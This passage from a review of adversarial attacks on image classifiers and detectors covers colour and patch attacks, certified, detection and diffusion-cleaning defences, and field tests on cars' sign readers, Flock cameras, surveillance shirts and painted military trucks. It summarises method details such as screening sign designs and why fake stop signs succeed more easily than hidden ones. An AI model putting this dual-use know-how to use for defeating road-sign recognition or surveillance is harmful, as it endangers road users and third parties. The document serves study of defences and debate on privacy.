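More recent work has improved these results with a smaller loss of accuracy on unaltered photos. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network only on norm-bounded attacks, then tested it on other attacks, including ReColorAdv. During training, they penalised large differences between the network's raw scores for an original photo and for its attacked version. The penalty raised accuracy under ReColorAdv from 44.9% to 65.5%, and accuracy on unaltered photos fell only from 91.2% to 89.4%.

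Dai and colleagues tested ten networks, each trained on a single kind of norm-bounded attack, against 12 attacks, including imitation snow and a kaleidoscope effect. The networks were much weaker when the attacker could choose the most effective method for each photo, and even the best network then got only 8.4% of photos right.

Developers can also update a network as new attacks appear. Training only on the newest attack tends to weaken the network's defence against older ones, so one version of the method also trains on earlier attacks at each update. After updates for four attacks, ending with ReColorAdv, the network's accuracy was 87.6% on unaltered photos, 72.4% under ReColorAdv and 34.9% under the worst of the four. Training on all four from the start gave higher accuracy under the worst attack (37.4%) but lower accuracy on unaltered photos (84.3%), and took 61 hours instead of 27.

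These attacks were all made directly on the network being tested, so the results are more informative than transfer tests. But a network that resists ReColorAdv may still fail on colour changes as strong as Natural Color Fool's.

### Proofs for simple colour shifts

A better search for misleading pictures might lower all the accuracies reported so far. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no change within a stated range can alter the model's answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

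The usual method is randomized smoothing. To protect against brightness changes, the program makes many copies of the photo, shifts the brightness of each copy by a random amount, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If an attacker brightens the photo, the random shifts simply centre on a slightly different value. Most of the copies the program might draw are then the same as before, so a label with a large majority keeps it. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the size of the change that the vote can withstand:

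$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The random shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The winning label gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.9 becomes about 1.28 and 0.1 becomes about −1.28. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.2 and the votes split 90% to 10%, then R is (0.2/2) × 2.56, or about 0.26, and no brightness shift smaller than R can change the answer. The program estimates the shares from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

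The original version of smoothing adds separate noise to every pixel, and R is then the largest total pixel change the guarantee covers. *TSS* (2020) explains that this fails for brightness and contrast changes because they change the pixels too much in total. Raising all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photo by 0.1 is a total change of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. With σ at 0.5 and a vote of 99.9% to 0.1%, the formula gives an R of only about 1.5. If the noise is added to the brightness setting instead, the same change has a size of only 0.1.

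This works neatly when two changes in a row amount to one change of the same kind. Brightening by 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3, and turning the hue by 20° and then 30° is the same as turning it by 50°. Contrast and saturation factors multiply instead, but their logarithms add. These equivalences are approximate because values that go past the end of the scale get cut off. *GSmooth* (2022) notes that more complex changes lack this property, which makes them much harder to certify.

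Even attacks with only a few parameters can be hard to defend against. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports a certified accuracy of 62% when an attacker can change contrast by up to 40% and brightness by up to 0.4. Certified accuracy was only 6% when the attacker could also move the picture by up to 15 pixels in either direction, even though the contrast and brightness ranges were half as wide.

An attacker who recolours regions separately, as ColorFool does, has many more parameters to change, such as 40 for 20 regions with two colour channels each. R limits the combined change, so if all 40 parameters move equally, each can move by only R/√40. With R at 0.26, that is about 0.04, compared with 0.18 when there are only two parameters. The vote would also be less decisive, because the classifier would have to recognise copies in which every region had a different random colour. Because the attacker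 can choose where the regions begin and end, a proof would have to cover every way of dividing the photo.

### Finding a patch that looks natural

A defender can look for the adversarial pattern on a physical object. NAPGuard, a detector from 2024, draws a box around anything it classifies as an adversarial patch, including patches that look natural. The system can then black out the box before detecting people or cars.

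*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences. The table gives person detectors' AP50 under attack, so a higher score means a better defence. T-SEA is a 2023 patch that doesn't look natural. The dog patch is the GAN-generated kind that Hu, Kung and colleagues printed on a T-shirt, and the diffusion patch comes from *Diffusion to Confusion*. NutNet and DIFFender use generative models to find regions that don't look like part of an ordinary picture.

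| Patch | No defence | NAPGuard | NutNet | DIFFender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-SEA | 36.6% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 47.6% |
| Dog patch | 73.5% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Diffusion patch | 71.2% | 74.0% | 81.3% | 72.1% |

NAPGuard adds 43 points against T-SEA but only 8 and 3 against the two natural-looking patches. Zheng and colleagues conclude that natural-looking patches evade defences better, but these patches were much weaker to begin with, so there was less damage to repair. With NAPGuard running, detectors did about as well against the dog patch as against T-SEA.

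NAPGuard's accuracy in locating the patches is better evidence. The area it marked had an overlap score of 77% with the real patch for T-SEA, but only 11% for the dog patch and 35% for the diffusion patch. Zheng and colleagues suggest that natural-looking patches were hard to find because the defences had been trained on too few similar ones. Earlier researchers thought the cause was fine detail that resembled the background, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking patches and others. When they retrained NAPGuard on a more varied collection, AP50 rose from 79.0% to 85.4% for the dog patch and from 71.4% to 85.7% for the diffusion patch. For two kinds of patch left out of the retraining, it rose from about 50% to more than 70%.

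Defences can also do worse on unfamiliar photos. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that NAPGuard's score for finding patches fell from 99.5% on the photo set it was trained on to between 43% and 58% on four others, partly because it often missed patches on small, distant objects. Another defence, PAD, mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches.

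Defenders can also choose the wrong detector if they test detectors only on patches like those they were trained on. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect patched photos using another network's internal responses. Classifiers using VGG16 did best on patches from the training data, often with 99% accuracy, but those using a vision transformer did best on new patches.

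In most of these tests, the attackers knew the person detector but did not account for the defence. When Zheng and colleagues tried adaptive attacks, which do account for it, several defences failed. PAD held up relatively well because it relies on a large segmentation model that is hard to attack with gradient-based methods. But PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. In photos of printed patches, it also misclassified people as patches and erased them. *DynamicPAE* (2024) describes another adaptive attack, which weakens the patch so that NAPGuard is less likely to detect it.

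Certified defences also exist for patches, but their proofs assume a limit on the number and size of the patches. Against a single T-SEA patch, two of these defences brought YOLOv3's AP50 to about 69%, compared with 87% for NAPGuard. A camouflage pattern that covers a whole car or outfit would exceed the size limit. It would also cause problems for any defence that blacks out the pattern, since that would remove most of the car or person from the picture.

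### Cleaning the whole picture

Some defences clean every picture without first checking for an attack. DiffPure, which *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes as the standard diffusion-based defence for images, adds random noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noise masks the attacker's fine changes, and the model fills in detail based on what it has learned from ordinary photos.

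A large recoloured area is much harder to hide with random noise, because the noise averages out over many pixels. Suppose an attack turns a beige wall blue across 10,000 pixels, and the cleaner adds noise with a standard deviation of 100 to each. The wall's average colour then changes by only about 100/√10,000, or 1. The wall is still recognisably blue, so the diffusion model is unlikely to turn it back to beige.

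Adding more noise lets the diffusion model change more of the picture, but also destroys more of the original. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) found on ImageNet that more noise made classifiers more robust but less accurate on clean photos.

Cleaning photos with a diffusion model can make even harmless colour changes a problem. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, point out that developers often train classifiers on randomly recoloured photos to help them handle odd colours. They usually don't train diffusion models this way, because the models would then generate odd colours. A diffusion cleaner therefore shifts an unusually coloured photo towards the colours it was trained on, which may cause the classifier to mislabel a photo it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

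Chen and Lu's own cleaner, which is trained to turn attacked pictures back into the originals, makes smaller changes than DiffPure. On ImageNet photos, its output typically differed from the input by about 5 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with about 14 for DiffPure. It also preserved accuracy better when colours varied. However, Chen and Lu tested only non-adaptive attacks and trained the cleaner on norm-bounded ones, so it may leave a recoloured wall unchanged.

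*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) tested cleaning on unrestricted attacks made with diffusion models and improved accuracy by an average of 10% over an earlier cleaner. It also reports good results against adaptive attacks, partly because one step of the defence prevents the attacker from computing a gradient. Blocking the gradient would not stop an attack like ColorFool, which uses only the model's predictions.

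### Checks across frames and sensors

A car or security camera records many frames, so a system can wait for several to agree before it acts. DiffSign's stop-sign design succeeded in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. If a car accepted a sign only when it was detected in at least eight of ten frames, and errors in different frames were independent, the design would pass this check 83% of the time in sunshine but only 4% at night.

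A pattern that stays in view often causes the same error in many frames, so the frames are not independent evidence. Requiring frames to agree therefore removes brief errors better than it stops a pattern designed to work from many distances and angles. Waiting for more frames also leaves a vehicle less time to brake.

A second kind of sensor can help more, because its errors have different causes. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so new paint barely changes the shape it records, and a camouflaged car still shows up as a solid object. Lidar is much less useful for signs, because a panel has the same shape whatever number is painted on it. A car could also check a stored map, which could show that a junction has a stop sign or that a motorway has no 5 km/h limit, but maps miss temporary signs and go out of date. Attackers can also target two sensors at once, as the 2021 attack did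 by using a reshaped traffic cone against both camera and lidar.

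## Have such patterns fooled systems in real use?

Researchers have fooled the traffic-sign recognition systems of a few production cars on test tracks and in car parks. The evidence on surveillance cameras and military drones is much more limited. It consists mainly of one public demonstration, an artist's test on his own camera, and photos of painted trucks.

### Speed signs on a desert track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tested whether altered speed-limit signs could fool a car already on sale. They worked for Harman, a supplier of car electronics, but had no access to the sign reader's software. They therefore built the attacks on their own classifiers, trained on photos of German signs, and relied on them transferring to the car's system.

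Speed signs mostly have black digits on a white background, so a coloured mark stands out. The researchers penalised every colour except shades of grey, hoping people would take the marks for wear or sun damage. They judged the resemblance by eye and did not test it with other people.

The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work on the car, so they screened the designs before printing any. They showed about 1,500 designs on a TV screen, photographed them from various angles and distances, and gave the photos to a second classifier. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it could read the unaltered sign. They picked the final set from these by hand, printed the signs at full size and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert. They then drove past the signs at 30 to 70 km/h for several laps.

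About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. A sign counted as successful if the car reported the wrong speed limit that the researchers had chosen or if its sign reader froze for about a minute, and as a failure if the car ignored it. The printed signs were the best of 1,500 candidates, so a typical design would do much worse. The researchers tested only one car, which they did not name.

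### Four newer cars in a car park

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found far fewer successes in a later study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from top-selling US brands, and presented the results at the NDSS security conference in February 2025.

All the attacks were printed patterns meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from the car. The researchers rebuilt three published methods: SIB, FTE and RP2, which adapts Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack to object detectors. They built each attack on two public detectors. Only one car read both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, and they tested each combination three times.

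In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. In the other two, both on the same car, it hid the stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the attacks' original transfer tests. FTE's creators had reported fooling a commercial car, but FTE failed on all four cars here. RP2 had transferred in only 18.9% of its creators' tests, yet one version fooled one of these cars in every run. Results on public detectors can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well an attack works on a particular car.

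#### Cars that remember a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues think the cars' memory of signs may be a major reason for the failures. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, because the car needs only one good look. A fake sign has the opposite advantage, since it has to fool the car only once. If the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to detect and remember a sign, the chances of success are:

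$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

Here f_j is the attack's success rate in stretch j. With five stretches and a rate of 50% in each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a fake sign 97%. The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but a pattern that works at one distance may be more likely to work at the next, which would narrow the gap between the two rates.

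The researchers then printed hiding attacks on stop signs and tested them outdoors on public detectors. The table compares the average success rate per video frame with the estimated rate for a whole approach to the sign at 25 to 35 mph. The transfer figures are averages over six detectors not used to build the attacks.

| Attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
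| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack fails if it works poorly over even one range of distances. In the white-box test, FTE worked in 88.9% of frames taken within 5 metres of the sign, but in only 3.1% of those taken between 15 and 20 metres.

But memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without this kind of memory resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled did remember signs. The low speed in the car park may also have made signs harder to hide. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had much longer to detect a sign than they would on a road.

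The same reasoning suggests that fake signs are a greater danger than disguised real ones. For SIB, the estimated transfer rate was 64.2% for a fake stop sign and 12.4% for hiding a real one. This fits DiffSign's high success rate on two production cars, where the attack worked if the car detected a sign that wasn't there. A disguise like AdvCam's stained stop sign is harder to make work, because it must keep the car from recognising a real sign all the way to the junction.

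### A wrapped Toyota

Flock sells cameras that read number plates and, the company says, can also identify a car by its make, colour, damage or roof rack. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen worked with Donut Media, a YouTube motoring channel, to test a car wrap on one of these cameras at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. He covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a pattern from his noRecognition project and had it driven past the camera. "We proved it was effective," he said afterwards, according to TechSpot.

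The camera still recorded the Yaris, but its software apparently did not classify it as a car. The test used Flock's commercial product, but Carscoops notes in *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* that it was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. Neither outlet's report includes a response from Flock. Stronger evidence would come from driving the same car past the camera many times, with and without the wrap, and publishing every result.

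Swearingen developed his patterns on other software. He says that he has run about 31 million tests and can defeat all 11 of the open-source detection programs he tried. These tests don't show that the patterns work on commercial products, because a company may train a public model further or combine it with other software. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* nevertheless concludes that the patterns can fool Flock cameras, Axon's police body cameras and devices running Clearview AI, a face recognition service.

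According to *DarkCogswell* (2026), on the amateur-radio website hamradio.my, five of the 11 models tested detect people, four detect faces and two recognise faces. One of the person detectors came from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera, so it is closer to a system in real use than most of the models are. In simulation, clothing with a full-coverage pattern hid the wearer from this detector in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%), compared with 90% for a standard YOLOv5. The project also tests a plain black garment of the same size and subtracts its success rate from the pattern's, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the body. These tests are weak evidence about the Toyota, since they concern people and faces.

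The Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* notes, in introducing an interview with Swearingen, that hiding a body is a different problem from hiding an identity. A shirt may keep a person detector from reporting its wearer while leaving the face visible to a recognition system. Swearingen's crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothing had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August.

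### A shirt in Berlin

The German artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes after Berlin's police installed object-recognition cameras outside Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying it. A screen showed a green box labelled "PERSON" around him, which vanished when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he moved it away.

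That camera belonged to Weckert and ran YOLO, a widely used family of open-source detectors. To design the shirt, he started with a random pattern and changed its colours and shapes until YOLO no longer detected a person. The police have not disclosed what software their cameras run, and Weckert says he can't promise that the shirt works on them. Koebler's demonstration also lacked a control, such as an ordinary shirt held up in the same way. Weckert plans to make a new pattern for every new version of YOLO.

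In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) worries that such products are "mostly security theater". He argues that nobody has reason to trust them without serious testing.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting photos of Russian military trucks with bold white markings painted over the usual dark green. TWZ, a military news site, identified two designs, zebra stripes and leaflike swirls. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels. The bloggers said the paint was meant to confuse the guidance systems of Ukrainian drones. James Patton Rogers, a drone expert at Cornell University, thought this was almost certainly the purpose, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage*.

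Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, gives a possible explanation in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a post by his laboratory, RNL. He says the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", so that they no longer resemble the classifier's training images. Russian vehicles usually share a few paint schemes, which a model can learn to associate with them. Stripes remove that cue and add a pattern that probably didn't appear on any truck in the training images.

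Humphreys expects any particular design to work only briefly. Ukraine's developers could retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, and Russia could then change the paint and restart the cycle. Retraining might even make the stripes a disadvantage, since few other trucks have them.

Weckert repeatedly tested his shirt's pattern on a particular model and changed it to lower that model's confidence, but the published accounts of the trucks describe no such process. The trucks' paint may simply be unusual, in which case any errors it causes are ordinary failures on unfamiliar images. Unusual paint is cheap and requires no knowledge of the drone's software, but the painter can't predict which models it will mislead.

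The reports do not measure how often the stripes have saved a truck. RNL notes in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that people still fly the drones remotely and can easily see a striped truck. Many drones also carry thermal cameras, and UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, cites a report that paint would not affect these at all. But RUSI, a British defence institute, says in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) that the effect depends partly on whether the paint reduces the vehicle's heat signature.

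### Patterns that people are allowed to notice

The Toyota, the shirt and the trucks are all conspicuous. Carscoops expects every driver on the road to notice the Toyota's wrap. Much of the laboratory work on vehicles and clothing tries to avoid attracting people's attention, but these users have less reason to. Swearingen wants to escape automatic tracking and isn't trying to hide from other drivers. A Russian truck crew would prefer to go unnoticed by people too, but may accept being easier for them to see if software is the greater threat.

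Some wearers want the attention. Weckert hopes that his shirt will teach people about surveillance and ways to protest against it. A critic whom Schneier quotes doubts that the products work reliably, but calls fashion "a visible sign of resistance". A shirt that looked ordinary would not serve that purpose, even if it fooled cameras.

Number plates are an exception, because police and other drivers must be able to read them. The journalist Benn Jordan has demonstrated a clear sticker that stops software from reading a plate correctly but leaves it readable to people. The researcher Max Harari has designed a grey pattern for the frame around the plate. Both are closer to the original idea of adversarial camouflage, as were the grey marks on the 2019 speed signs.

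### Privacy and public safety

Supporters of these patterns mainly object to the scale of automatic surveillance. The Blaze reports that Flock has more than 100,000 cameras in the United States, and Harari complains that they add every passing plate to a searchable database without a warrant. Drivers have no practical way to refuse, so Swearingen describes his patterns as a way to "opt out of being tracked". He says he felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might track the participants. Weckert fears that Berlin's system could send police after homeless people for lying on the ground. Errors and abuse add to these concerns. Jalopnik reports that officers have used plate readers to stalk their wives, that 32% of Flock's stolen-car alerts were false in a Los Angeles police audit, and that the cameras in Roseville, California, read only 29% of plates correctly.

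The patterns also protect people whom the police have good reason to look for. Police use detection software to search far more footage than officers could watch, and a wrap that hides a protester's car would also hide a kidnapper's. Sellers can't check what their customers intend to do. Some automatic alerts may also help people, such as those for a fight, an abandoned package or somebody who has collapsed. A plate sticker could also cause harm if it made a camera misread the plate as another driver's. Clothing might endanger its wearer, because automatic braking relies on detecting pedestrians and a pattern designed for a surveillance camera might also fool a car's detector. Swearingen and Weckert did not test for this in their demonstrations. Altered road signs are more directly dangerous, because a car that misses a stop sign can hit someone who never agreed to the experiment.

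Both arguments assume that the patterns work, and people may rely on them before anyone has shown that they do. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) reports that advocates had already approached several of its researchers about using such techniques in high-risk situations, although the study found that physical testing was minimal. A protester who trusts an untested shirt may take risks they would otherwise avoid. A shirt that works can obstruct the automatic search of everyone who passes, which is the part of surveillance the two sides most disagree about, but its wearer still appears on the recording.
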